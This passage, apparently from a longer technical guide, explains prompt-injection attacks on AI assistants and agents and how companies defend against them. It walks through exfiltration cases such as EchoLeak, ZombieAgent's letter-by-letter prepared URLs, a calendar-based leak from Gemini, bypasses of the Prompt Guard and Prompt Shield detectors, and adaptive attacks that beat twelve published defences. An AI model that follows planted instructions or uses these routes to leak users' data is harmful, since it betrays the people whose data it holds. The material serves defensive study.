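Only the last of these stops the data from getting out. Microsoft did not tell Rehberger what it had changed, but he noticed that Copilot no longer displayed links and that his attacks had stopped working. Prompt injection was still possible. Amazon fixed a similar leak in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by not displaying links, according to Rehberger's survey *Trust No AI* (2024).

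### OpenAI's URL check

OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to keep showing links and images, so from December 2023 the ChatGPT website used an OpenAI service named url_safe to check each one's address before displaying it. Willison (2023) welcomed this but found it "a bit weird" that OpenAI did not simply block all images from other sites.

The check worked only if the app on the user's device requested it and acted on the result, and the iPhone app never requested it. Rehberger warned about this, but in 2024 OpenAI released Mac and Android apps with the same gap. That gap allowed the false memory in ChatGPT to send out entire conversations through the Mac app. According to Embrace The Red, OpenAI closed that route in September 2024, nine months after adding the check to the website.

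The check also had gaps where it did run. Gregory Schwartzman's *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) described an attack that made ChatGPT open a different address for each character of the stolen data. ChatGPT opened at most ten addresses per prompt, so the attacker got up to ten characters at a time. Schwartzman expected a "cat and mouse game" for as long as ChatGPT could open arbitrary addresses.

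### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security reported EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that got past all of the several checks Microsoft had put between an injection and a leak. The attacker sent an email, and the data leaked when the user later asked Copilot an ordinary work question. The user didn't have to click anything. The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructed the attack from public accounts, and Willison explained the gaps in the filters.

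| Check | What it should have done | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Kept planted instructions away from the model | The email read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI |
| Link filter | Removed links to outside sites | It overlooked a second Markdown notation, which gives the address separately at the end of the text |
| Image filter | Removed images from outside sites | It overlooked the same notation |
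| Browser's list of permitted image servers | Blocked images from unknown servers | A Microsoft Teams server on the list would fetch any address passed to it |

The two filters removed addresses only in the notation their programmers had thought of. A safer filter would parse the answer exactly as the app does when displaying it, then remove every address that isn't on an approved list. GitLab made this kind of fix in 2025, after a similar leak through its chatbot, by allowing links and images only from trusted domains.

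The browser's list of permitted servers blocked direct requests to the attacker's server. It failed because one server on the list would forward requests to any other server. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and said it had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

Reddy and Gujral also considered which defences would have helped, but ran no experiments. They expect that strictly limiting where the app may load images from would have prevented the leak, and that marking outside text as external would not have been enough.

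### Spelling out data with prepared addresses

Later in 2025, the security firm Radware published ShadowLeak, an attack in which ChatGPT's research agent took data from a user's Gmail and added it to a web address on the attacker's server. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, OpenAI responded with a stricter rule that ChatGPT could open a web address only exactly as it had received it, with nothing added.

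Radware's *ZombieAgent*, published in January 2026, describes a way around OpenAI's rule against ChatGPT changing web addresses. The attacker's email lists a complete address for each letter, each digit and the space. ChatGPT finds the secret and opens the addresses that spell it out, in order. The attacker then reads the secret from the order of the requests in his log. ChatGPT follows the rule because it opens each address unchanged.

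The list has 26 + 10 + 1 = 37 addresses. Each request tells the attacker which of the 37 ChatGPT chose, which is log₂ 37, or about 5.2 bits of information. A six-digit login code is one of a million possibilities, or about 19.9 bits. Spelled out one digit at a time, it takes six requests. In theory four would be enough, because 37⁴ is about 1.9 million, but the model would have to convert the code into another number system first. A longer list makes the theft faster:

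| Prepared addresses | Bits per request | Requests for a six-digit code |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 20 |
| 10, one per digit | 3.3 | 6 |
| 37, one per letter, digit and space | 5.2 | 6, one per digit |
| 1,000, one per group of three digits | 10 | 2 |

A limit on the number of requests therefore protects long documents much better than short secrets. Leaking a 2,000-character email with Radware's list would take 2,000 requests, which a product could easily detect. But a login code would still have fitted into a single answer under the limit of ten addresses that Schwartzman found in 2024.

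Requests can also arrive in the wrong order, and a browser may skip an address it has just opened. Radware dealt with the order by preparing a separate address for each character at each position in the secret, which takes 360 addresses for ten positions of letters and digits. Rehberger has suggested that an agent should never open the same address twice in a session. That would disrupt the simple version, which has one address per character, because a code such as 551234 needs the address for 5 twice. It wouldn't stop Radware's version, which never uses an address more than once.

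Radware reported ZombieAgent in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. ChatGPT stopped opening links from emails unless the links met conditions such as appearing in a well-known public index, according to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*.

OpenAI explained the reasoning in January 2026. A crawler with no access to conversations records addresses on the public web. If an address was already there, nobody can have composed it from a particular user's data, so the agent may open it automatically. For any other address, ChatGPT looks for another site or shows the user a warning. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, the warning sometimes includes the information that would be sent.

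This makes the attack harder, because the attacker must first get his pages into the index, but it does not rule the attack out. Rehberger notes in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that any larger website probably has 36 indexed pages already, and the attacker can assign a letter or digit to each. OpenAI acknowledges this in its paper. Rehberger still considers the index a significant improvement.

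Anthropic had a similar rule for Claude's web_fetch tool and ran into the same problem. Claude could open only addresses that came from the user, a search or a page it had already fetched. The last source left a gap, which Ayush Paul made public in July 2026. He built a website for a made-up coffee shop that showed Claude a fake security check. To pass, Claude had to find the user's profile by following links letter by letter. By following the links on each page, Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer.

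Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic fixed it by no longer letting web_fetch follow links on the pages it fetches. This makes the tool somewhat less convenient for Claude users. An attacker might still try to get a set of letter pages into the search results, though nobody has reported such an attack.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both stopped the model from writing its own addresses but let it choose among addresses the attacker had written. Choosing one of 37 addresses sends as much information as typing one of 37 characters. Limiting a tool to reading doesn't prevent this either. dyb points out in *The Read-Only Lie* that web_fetch could not post anything to a website and that Paul's attack did not require it to.

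### When the exit is a calendar

Checks on web addresses don't help if the data never goes to an outside address. In January 2026, the security firm Miggo published an attack on Google's Gemini assistant that used only the calendar (SiliconANGLE, *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data*, 2026). The attacker sends the user an invitation with instructions in the description. Later, the user asks Gemini whether they have any meetings on Tuesday. Gemini reads the invitation along with the other events, summarises the user's private meetings and saves the summary in the description of a new event. Then it gives the user a harmless answer.

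With many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could see the new event and read the summary, according to The Hacker News. Google has since fixed the flaw. Who can read an event depends on the calendar's sharing settings, which the user may have chosen years ago, so creating an event can look private to the user when it isn't. The security firm Praetorian concludes more generally that data may get out through any field, log, database entry or file a model can write to.

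Even a message that only the user can read may leak data. Microsoft's agent Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. In May 2026, Willison described how an injection could make the agent include images from an outside server in such an email. When the user opened the message, the mail program fetched the images and sent the server the data contained in their addresses. The data could include links that let anyone who had them download the user's files.

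### Rules for what may leave

The check belongs on the server, in code that every answer and every tool call has to pass through. If each app has to request the check, a new app can leave it out, as ChatGPT's Mac app did. If the server removes forbidden addresses before it delivers the answer, the app can't load them. The server must also check every request. Microsoft's consumer version of Copilot applied its protection against leaks only to the first one, so in an attack called Reprompt the researchers told Copilot to do everything twice, The Hacker News reports. Server checks cause a short delay, and they make it harder to show an answer word by word as the model writes it, because the server needs a whole address before it can check it.

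An agent should send data only to destinations on an approved list. The alternative is to check outgoing data for secrets. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested how well this works by giving an agent a fake secret and a web page to summarise. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, ignored openly worded instructions to send the secret out. When the page described the secret as a signature that every summary needed, GPT-4o sent it in all 20 trials.

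A filter that searched outgoing text for the secret caught exact copies but missed the secret every time the model wrote it backwards. Rahman and Kim improved the filter so that it could undo five common disguises, but in every trial it missed a sixth, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. A list of permitted destinations blocked every leak, since it doesn't depend on recognising the secret. Rahman and Kim point out that this result follows from how the list works, so it isn't a discovery.

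The attack rates don't carry over to current products, because the tested agent took only a single action and the ChatGPT product resisted all 48 valid attempts with similar pages. The filter's weakness is still relevant to current products, because any model that can disguise text in a way the programmers didn't foresee can get past it.

Rahman and Kim's results also show why code, rather than the model, should compare server names. They gave the attacker's server a name that began with the trusted server's name, and GPT-4o sent the secret there in 70 percent of trials. Code that compares the full names would detect the difference.

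A list is only as good as the servers on it, and several well-known names turned out to be exits:

- The email product Superhuman allowed images from Google's document server, which also hosts Google Forms. An injected email made it submit the contents of other emails to the attacker's form.
- Claude Cowork could reach Anthropic's own servers. PromptArmor had it upload the user's files there with the attacker's API key, so that they landed in the attacker's account. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes the same route.
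- The default list of Google's programming tool Antigravity included a public service for recording web requests.
- Salesforce had let one of its listed domains expire. The researchers registered it and received the data themselves.

A server should therefore be on the list only if outsiders can't collect data through it. The team has to follow redirects to their final destination and should review the list regularly. The office assistant from the first section could likewise be allowed to send email on its own only to colleagues and established business contacts. This would have stopped it from mailing the payroll file to an unknown address, but not to a supplier who had planted the instructions.

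Lists of allowed addresses limit the user more than any other rule. An assistant that answers questions about company files can manage with a short list. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) argues that a research assistant cannot, because its value comes from access to the open web. OpenAI also fears that a strict list would produce so many warnings that users would learn to click through them. For research assistants, an index of public addresses is the better compromise. It still allows a small leak, so these products should not hold login codes or passwords in the same context as untrusted content.

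Remote images are easier to give up. The product can display pictures from its own servers and show all others as plain text. Users lose some product photos, maps and logos in their answers. Fetching remote images through the product's own server still leaks data if that server requests an address the model wrote, as the Teams server did in EchoLeak.

Removing invisible characters takes almost no effort. The product should remove them from both the text it gives the model and the text it displays, because tag characters can hide instructions as well as stolen data. A few emoji, including the flags of England, Scotland and Wales, use tag characters legitimately, but the code can make an exception for those exact sequences.

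Finally, a team should treat anything the assistant writes where others can read it as a way for private data to get out, including calendar events, comments, support tickets and shared files. Before saving an entry, code can check who will be able to read it. If the context contains both private data and untrusted content, the assistant can save the entry as private or prepare a draft for the user to approve. Willison recommends such approval for support-ticket replies that an attacker could read. The user then has to do some of the assistant's work by hand, such as sharing an event with colleagues or posting a reply.

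## What input filters catch and what they miss

Controls on outgoing data take effect only after the model has read the attacker's text. Many products therefore also have an input filter, a program that inspects untrusted content before the model reads it.

Some filters use fixed rules to delete things like invisible characters. Others are detectors, which classify text by whether it looks like an injection. The two kinds fail in different ways, so a team should evaluate them separately.

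### Cleaning by fixed rule

A fixed rule works well against the invisible tag characters from the Copilot attack. They occupy their own range of Unicode numbers, so an attacker can't get around the rule by choosing other words. A fixed rule also works against imitations of the special markers that separate the parts of the context. Only the product's own code has a reason to write a marker that opens a user's turn, so a filter can remove one from an email whatever the email is about.

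Text that a page contains but doesn't display is harder to remove. An author can hide words through colour, size or position, so the filter has to determine what a person would see. Some hidden text is also legitimate, such as image descriptions for blind readers.

*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) describes a cleaner that removes more kinds of text, still without using a model. Besides forged chat turns, it removes passages that address the agent about its task, passages that dictate a tool call, and claims that a payee's account number has changed. The paper pairs the cleaner with a check on where each message or payment goes. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the standard attack never got an agent to send anything to the attacker's target with any of the three models tested. Replayed texts from an automated attacker that had not adapted to this defence succeeded in 0.6 percent of cases on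 average.

One of the cleaner's rules deletes passages in the exact format of the standard attack, so the perfect result is weak evidence of how the cleaner handles other wording. The rule about account numbers would also delete an honest notice from a supplier that has changed banks. A rule that depends on what a sentence means can miss attacks and damage honest text, even though it always gives the same result for the same input.

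The cleaner is useful even when the other check would have blocked the payment. Lim and colleagues point out that blocking only the payment leaves the agent pursuing the attacker's goal and neglecting the user's request. Removing the attacker's text early lets the agent continue with the user's task.

### How a detector reaches its verdict

A detector is usually a small language model trained to sort text into categories. Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024) describes a typical one, which the company released for public download that July. Meta trained an existing multilingual model on labelled examples of harmless web text, ordinary chatbot requests, and known injections and jailbreaks. It also included synthetic injections and material from its own attacks on earlier versions of the detector.

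The detector scores each text against three labels: benign, injection and jailbreak. "Injection" means the text seems to contain out-of-place commands. "Jailbreak" means the text explicitly tries to override the model's instructions. Meta recommends acting on both of these labels when the text comes from a third party, but only on the jailbreak label when it comes from the user, because users are supposed to give instructions.

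The product team then sets a threshold, the score above which the product treats a text as an attack. Two figures describe the result. Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both. Meta reported these figures for Prompt-Guard-86M:

| Test material | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
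| Injections from the same collections as the training data | 99.5% | 0.8% |
| Jailbreaks from the same collections | 99.9% | 0.4% |
| Jailbreaks from an unfamiliar collection | 97.5% | 3.9% |
| The same unfamiliar jailbreaks in eight languages | 91.5% | 5.3% |
| Indirect injections from an unfamiliar collection | 71.4% | 1.0% |

The last row is closest to the email assistant's situation, and there the detector missed more than a quarter of the attacks. These attacks differed from the ones it was trained on, but nobody had adapted them to the detector.

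Long documents are more likely to trigger false alarms. The detector reads at most 512 tokens at a time, a few hundred words, so Meta advises splitting longer texts and checking each piece. If each harmless piece has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, a harmless document of 20 pieces has about an 18 percent chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of triggering at least one.

Detectors can also look better than they are because of how developers summarise their performance. One common measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. Meta's model card *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* gives the first version of Prompt Guard an AUC of 0.987, where 1 is perfect, but that version caught only 21.2 percent of attacks when the threshold was set to allow 1 percent false alarms. In Meta's earlier test,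 it caught 71.4 percent at the same false-alarm rate, so the choice of test material changed the result more than threefold.

The larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught 97.5 percent at that setting, and the smaller one caught 88.7 percent. Meta attributes the improvement to a new training method that makes the model reliably give its highest scores to texts resembling known injections. In its *Prompt Guard* documentation, Meta now tells developers to switch to Prompt Guard 2. According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, the 97.5 percent figure comes from a proprietary dataset, so outsiders can't check it.

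Mozilla.ai's page on the same detector, also titled *Prompt Guard*, lists results on public data. Prompt Guard 2 caught 97 percent of the attacks in one collection, a measure called recall. On another collection, its F1 score was 0.24. F1 is an average of recall and precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and is never below the lower of the two. The detector therefore caught less than a quarter of the attacks in that collection, or more than three quarters of its alarms were false, or both. It also raised false alarms on 3.2 percent of the texts in a harmless collection.

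Other detectors' performance varies as much. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests in which one, Attention Tracker, had a perfect AUC on standard benchmarks but missed 69 percent of the attacks in another collection. A very simple adaptive attack raised the miss rate to 100 percent. A team that wants to know how a detector will perform on its customers' email has to test it on similar email.

### Two bypasses in 2024

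Within days of Meta's release of Prompt-Guard-86M, the security firm Robust Intelligence found a way around it. Its researchers compared the detector with the model Meta had built it from and noticed that training had hardly changed how it represented some common tokens. From this they worked out a simple mechanical change to the text that left prompts understandable to a language model. *Bypassing Meta’s LLaMA Classifier* (2024) reports that the detector recognised all 450 test prompts before the change and only one afterwards. Meta acknowledged the problem and began working on a fix.

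Prompt Shield, Microsoft's commercial detector, had similar gaps. It is part of Azure AI Content Safety, a service that developers can put in front of a model. Mindgard's *Bypassing Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* reports that Prompt Shield at first detected 89 percent of a set of jailbreak prompts. The security firm then tried five ways of altering individual characters. Four reduced detection by 78 to 100 percent, while the fifth improved it by about 12 percent. Seven techniques that replaced or misspelled whole words reduced detection by only 5 to 13 percent.

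Mindgard reported the problem with Prompt Shield to Microsoft in June 2024. Microsoft rated it as moderate and had deployed stronger mitigations by October.

Both firms tested mainly openly harmful prompts, which should be easier to detect than a sentence planted in an invoice. Their alterations left the meaning of the prompts intact, so part of the remedy is to use fixed rules to convert text to a standard form before running the detector. This would not help against an attacker who uses ordinary characters and chooses his words well.

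### Twelve defences against attackers who could adapt

The most thorough test of such attackers is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025). Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The title reflects how, in practice, attackers study a defence after a team deploys it.

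All their attacks repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes a text, scores how well it works against the defended system, keeps the most promising versions and uses them to write the next ones. They used four kinds of attacker:

- **Search.** A language model rewrites promising texts, and another model scores the results from 1 to 10. The program can make up to 800 attempts in each case.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacking model gets five tries in a row and sees the system's output and a score after each. Over many such sessions, training adjusts the attacking model so that it gets better at beating this particular defence.
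- **Gradient.** A program uses the target model's internal calculations to work out which tokens to change. The researchers consider this method unreliable and used it against only one defence.
- **People.** More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls after each attempt.

The defences fall into four families. The table gives the success rates of the automated attacks.

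| Family | Defence | What it should stop | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, which marks off outside text | Injection | Over 95% |
| Prompting | Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after outside text | Injection | Over 95% |
| Prompting | RPO, an automatically optimised warning | Jailbreaks | 96% (gradient), 98% (reinforcement learning) |
| Training | StruQ | Injection | Every case tested |
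| Training | Meta SecAlign | Injection | 96% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| Detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Injection | Over 90% |
| Detectors | PIGuard | Injection | 71% |
| Hidden tests | Data Sentinel | Injection | Every case tested |
| Hidden tests | MELON | Injection | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Meta SecAlign had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time. Nasr and colleagues measured success rates as low as 1 percent for the same attacks against spotlighting and sandwiching. The defences stopped the benchmark's attacks but not the ones an adaptive attacker wrote afterwards.

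The defences with hidden tests are also a form of detection. Data Sentinel instructs a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the document. If the model fails, the document has presumably interfered, so the product rejects it. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they probably came from the document, not the user. Attackers found text that passed Data Sentinel's test, and text that took effect only in MELON's run with the user's request.

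Human contestants did at least as well as the programs. They produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting, 178 against sandwiching and 69 against MELON, and hundreds against the detectors. Across 29 shared scenarios, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search program succeeded in 69 percent. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75 percent.

The detailed figures for the detectors, from agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, show how much each one hindered the user. The fixed attack is a standard text from AgentDojo, and the last column counts only cases where the search succeeded.

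| Detector | User tasks completed | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the search | Median attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |

The contest used the improved second version of PromptGuard, Meta's detector. It interfered little with the user's tasks but hardly reduced the success of the fixed attack. PIGuard stopped that attack completely and resisted the search best, but with it the agent completed only about half as many tasks. Protect AI's detector disrupted the agent's work as much as PIGuard did but gave much less protection. Nasr and colleagues excluded the cases where it stopped a theft only because it mistook the secret the attacker wanted for an attack and deleted it.

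The choice of model also mattered. The search succeeded in 75 percent of cases against GPT-5 Mini with no detector. Its success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro was higher than that for three of the four detectors. Combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks either.

These rates are the share of cases in which the search found at least one working text, sometimes after hundreds of failures, so they do not mean that nine out of ten hostile emails would get through. Individual submissions in the human contest succeeded much less often, between 1 and 24 percent of the time against PromptGuard, depending on the model.

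The test conditions also favoured the attacker. The researchers assumed plenty of computing power, and the search program received the detector's confidence score after every attempt. They tested the defences on different benchmarks, following each defence's original paper, so they warn against using the results to rank the defences. The AgentDojo tests used a sample of 80 cases and left out the banking tasks.

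An attacker who sends one email to a company he knows nothing about starts with none of these advantages, but he can practise beforehand. Several of the detectors are free to download, so he can read their confidence scores on his own computer. He can also subscribe to many of the products that use them and test his text on his own account. Making 21 attempts by hand, the median against PromptGuard, would take him an afternoon. A team should therefore assume a determined attacker will get a text past its detector, even if most attackers never try.

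### Why the wording does not settle the matter

Better training data would close some of these gaps, but whether a sentence is an attack can depend on who wrote it. An email saying that the flooring supplier has changed banks is routine if the supplier wrote it and attempted theft if an impostor did. A detector that uses only the text gives both emails the same score, so it will misclassify one of them at any threshold.

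Many of the successful attack texts in Nasr and colleagues' tests presented the attacker's action as a routine step that the user's task required, as an office procedure might. They contained no threats and no demand to ignore earlier instructions. A detector strict enough to flag them would also flag many real procedures. The email in the EchoLeak attack got past Microsoft's classifier similarly, because it read like a request to its human recipient.

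*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining planted content as a prompt injection, however it is worded, when it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. The paper studies task tampering, in which the attacker corrupts the result of the agent's current task instead of giving it a new one.

In one case, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record. The record shows an authorised refund of $899.99. The buyer, who is allowed to submit evidence, writes something that would justify $1,074.99. The agent is supposed to read the buyer's evidence and issue a refund, so the document and the tool call are both expected, and only the amount is wrong. If the user had only asked what the buyer claimed, a false claim would be misinformation rather than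 an injection, because the buyer is the right source for that answer.

The researchers built 90 such cases, set in an office, a software project and an online marketplace. They wrote 1,343 attacks that each misstate one kind of thing, and tested five models. They also tested a filter from a defence called DRIFT, in which a language model looks for and deletes text in tool results that conflicts with the user's request. The table shows how often each kind of attack succeeded, averaged over the five models.

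| What the text misstates | How it would justify the larger refund | No defence | With deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | It tells the agent to pay $1,074.99 | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule for deciding | It cites a policy of adding repair costs | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences | It predicts a payment dispute if the refund is lower | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The available options | It claims the system can't process a lower amount | 19.0% | 3.9% |
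| The meaning of a record | It claims $899.99 leaves out a repair allowance | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The current facts | It gives $1,074.99 as the authorised total | 18.6% | 12.1% |

The filter worked well against text that told the agent what to do, but much less well against text that stated a false fact. In a closer look at two of the models, it completely removed 78 to 85 percent of the attacks on the agent's goal, but only 26 to 34 percent of the false facts and false readings of a record. The difference persisted when the attacks were rewritten to avoid detection.

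Deleting text this way did little harm to the agents' ordinary work. With the filter, agents completed 98 percent of tasks when there was no attack, and the filter redacted a legitimate result in fewer than 5 percent of runs. But the filter needs extra calls to a language model, so it costs more to run than a small detector.

Even without a defence, the attacks succeeded in only 17.0 percent of runs. The cases are simulated, and each user request specifies which source the agent should rely on. Real requests often don't specify this, which probably makes the attacks harder to resist. But a real attacker can't be sure that anyone will give the agent a task that matches the attack.

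Zhang and colleagues conclude that a filter should also check whether a source has the authority to settle the question it addresses. This check requires information about where the text came from and what the user wanted, which a detector that processes an email in isolation doesn't have.

### Ten hostile documents in a million

Even a detector with good test results can produce mostly false alarms, because hostile documents are rare. If an assistant reads a million documents, ten of which contain an injection, a detector with 95 percent recall and a 1 percent false-alarm rate would catch nine or ten of the injections and flag about 10,000 harmless documents. Those rates are close to what Meta reports for Prompt Guard 2.

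| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 10,000 | about 990,000 | 999,990 |

The detector would flag about 10,000 harmless documents to catch nine or ten hostile ones, so roughly one in 1,050 flagged documents would be hostile. For half the flagged documents to be hostile at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

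If a company's 1,000 employees each had the assistant read 50 documents a day, it would read 50,000 a day, or a million in 20 working days. A 1 percent false-positive rate would produce 500 false alarms a day, and a security analyst who spent two minutes on each would need almost 17 hours to review them. At the 3.2 percent rate that Mozilla.ai measured, the filter would raise 1,600 false alarms a day.

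Nobody knows the real share of hostile documents, so ten in a million is only an illustration. If 1,000 in a million were hostile, as might happen during a campaign against the company, about 9 percent of the alarms would be real. The same detector can therefore be nearly useless day to day but quite helpful during such a campaign. A team can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector will then miss more attacks, starting with those that read most like ordinary mail.

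False alarms also do more harm if the product deletes whatever the detector flags. An employee whose supplier's invoice disappears from a summary won't know that a filter removed it. A milder response is to keep the document but block the assistant's more dangerous tools while the document is in the context. The employee still gets a summary, and a false alarm only makes the assistant less convenient to use.

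### What filters are good for

Detectors need so little compute that a product can run them on all its input. Meta reports that the larger Prompt Guard 2 model takes about 92 milliseconds and the smaller one about 19. The original Prompt Guard was small enough to run without a graphics processor, and a team could add it to a product without changing the main model.

Input filters also stop crude attacks, which may well be most of them. Meta warned in 2024 that adaptive attacks could get past its detector, but recommended it because less motivated attackers usually use common, easily recognised phrases. Several of the live web pages that Sewani found contained such phrases. An attacker who disguises text to get past the detector also has to make sure that the main model still follows it. Meta found that some of the elaborate prompts that work on large models are easier for a small detector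 to recognise.

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes the package of filters, including Prompt Guard 2, that Meta uses in its own products. *Cybersecurity for Agents* reports that attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 17.6 percent of the time without the package and 1.7 percent of the time with the whole package. These were fixed attacks, so the figures show how well the package handles known techniques.

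Chennabasappa and colleagues call their package a "final layer of defense". The results of *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr and colleagues, make that a risky role for a detector, because nothing after it would stop an attack that gets through. Nasr and colleagues see detectors as a "useful—but limited" part of a broader defence. When a team decides which tools to give its assistant, it should assume that the detector has missed an attack.

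A filter's log of flagged documents can also show that one sender has tried 30 versions of the same text. The team can train the detector on these examples from its own mail, and Meta found that such training produced the best results. To limit analysts' workload, the team can send them only the highest-scoring documents and groups of similar texts, and store the rest. If an employee later reports a strange answer, an investigator can look up which documents the assistant had read and how the detector had scored them.

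## Training models to ignore planted instructions

Once a hostile document gets past the input filter, the outcome depends on whether the model follows the instructions in it. Developers try to prevent this by changing how outside text looks to the model or by training the model to ignore planted instructions. Four methods date from 2024: Microsoft's spotlighting, OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, and StruQ and SecAlign, which researchers tried on openly available models.

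### Spotlighting

Spotlighting needs no training. The product alters outside text before the model reads it, and the developer's instructions explain the alteration. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, described three forms:

- Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the document and tells the model to obey nothing in between.
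- Datamarking replaces every space in the document with an unusual character, so the marks run through the whole text.
- Encoding rewrites the document in a scheme such as base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits that a capable model can still read.

To test them, Hines and colleagues generated 1,000 documents containing variations on one attack, which told the model to forget its instructions and answer with a single keyword. The attack worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo at least about half the time. A warning in the developer's instructions made almost no difference, and delimiters halved the success rate. When the model summarised documents, datamarking lowered the rate to 3.1 percent and encoding to zero. When it answered questions about them, datamarking lowered the rate to 8.0 percent and encoding to 1.8 percent.

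Datamarking did not measurably harm the model's ordinary work. Encoding caused GPT-3.5 Turbo to make many more mistakes, so Hines and colleagues recommended it only for the strongest models. They advised against relying on delimiters, because an attacker who learns the symbols can write them too.

Spotlighting is meant to remind the model throughout a document that the text comes from outside. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserts a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. Google's experiments suggest that this worked mainly by breaking up the phrases that trigger obedience, so that the model received them as different tokens. Google therefore expected it to work poorly against attacks in some languages. An attacker can also search for wording that works despite spotlighting, as Nasr and colleagues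 did. Microsoft uses spotlighting alongside detectors and other controls, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

### StruQ and SecAlign

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) returns to Willison's hope for separate slots for instructions and data, and adds training so that the model doesn't treat data as instructions. The application sends the developer's instruction and the outside text separately. A small program joins them with separators made of reserved tokens and deletes anything in the outside text that could pass for a separator. This blocks a strong attack in which a document contains a fake end to the model's answer, followed by a new instruction in the product's own format.

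The separators have no effect until the model learns what they mean. Chen and colleagues took models that could only continue text and trained them on ordinary tasks and on tasks with an extra instruction hidden in the data. The correct answer always followed the developer's instruction and ignored any hidden one.

In Chen and colleagues' first tests of StruQ, every hand-written attack succeeded less than 2 percent of the time. Automated attacks succeeded more often. One of these, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), repeatedly replaces tokens in the attack text to make the model more likely to give the reply the attacker wants. At each step, it uses the model's internal calculations to find replacements that should help, tests a batch of them and keeps the best one. StruQ reduced GCG's success rate on Llama, Meta's open model, from 97 to 58 percent. The researchers wrote that StruQ was not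 yet fully secure.

SecAlign keeps StruQ's separators and filter but changes the training. In one example from *SecAlign* (2024), the instruction is to write a Python function that determines whether a number is prime, but the data also contains a question about whether dinosaurs exist. The training data pairs a good answer, which contains only the function, with a bad one that responds to the planted question. Training makes the good answer more likely relative to the bad one, whereas StruQ trains the model only on good answers. A program can create SecAlign's examples by joining existing tasks, so they need no human labelling.

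According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), SecAlign reduced the success rates of both hand-written attacks and GCG to nearly zero in early tests. In that paper, Narisetty and colleagues present attacks designed around the internal architecture of models trained this way. They report that these attacks succeeded up to 85 to 95 percent of the time against StruQ, SecAlign and a successor, on previously unseen prompts.

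### OpenAI's instruction hierarchy

An assistant has to follow some instructions from users while respecting the developer's limits, so a division between instructions and data is too coarse. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) instead ranks the parts of the context, with the developer's message highest, followed by the user's messages, the model's own output, and finally tool results such as web pages.

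The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is consistent with the higher-ranked ones. A car salesman bot should switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but it should not sell the customer a car for a dollar. When instructions conflict, the model should ignore the lower-ranked one, or refuse if it cannot proceed otherwise.

Wallace and colleagues trained a model on examples of compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. They also trained a second model to write injections, inserted these into search results, and trained the first model to give the answer it would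 have given without the injections.

This training treated every instruction in a web page or other tool result as a conflict. That is safer, but it could stop the assistant from helping when an employee tells it to do whatever Priya asks in her email. Wallace and colleagues listed this as something to refine.

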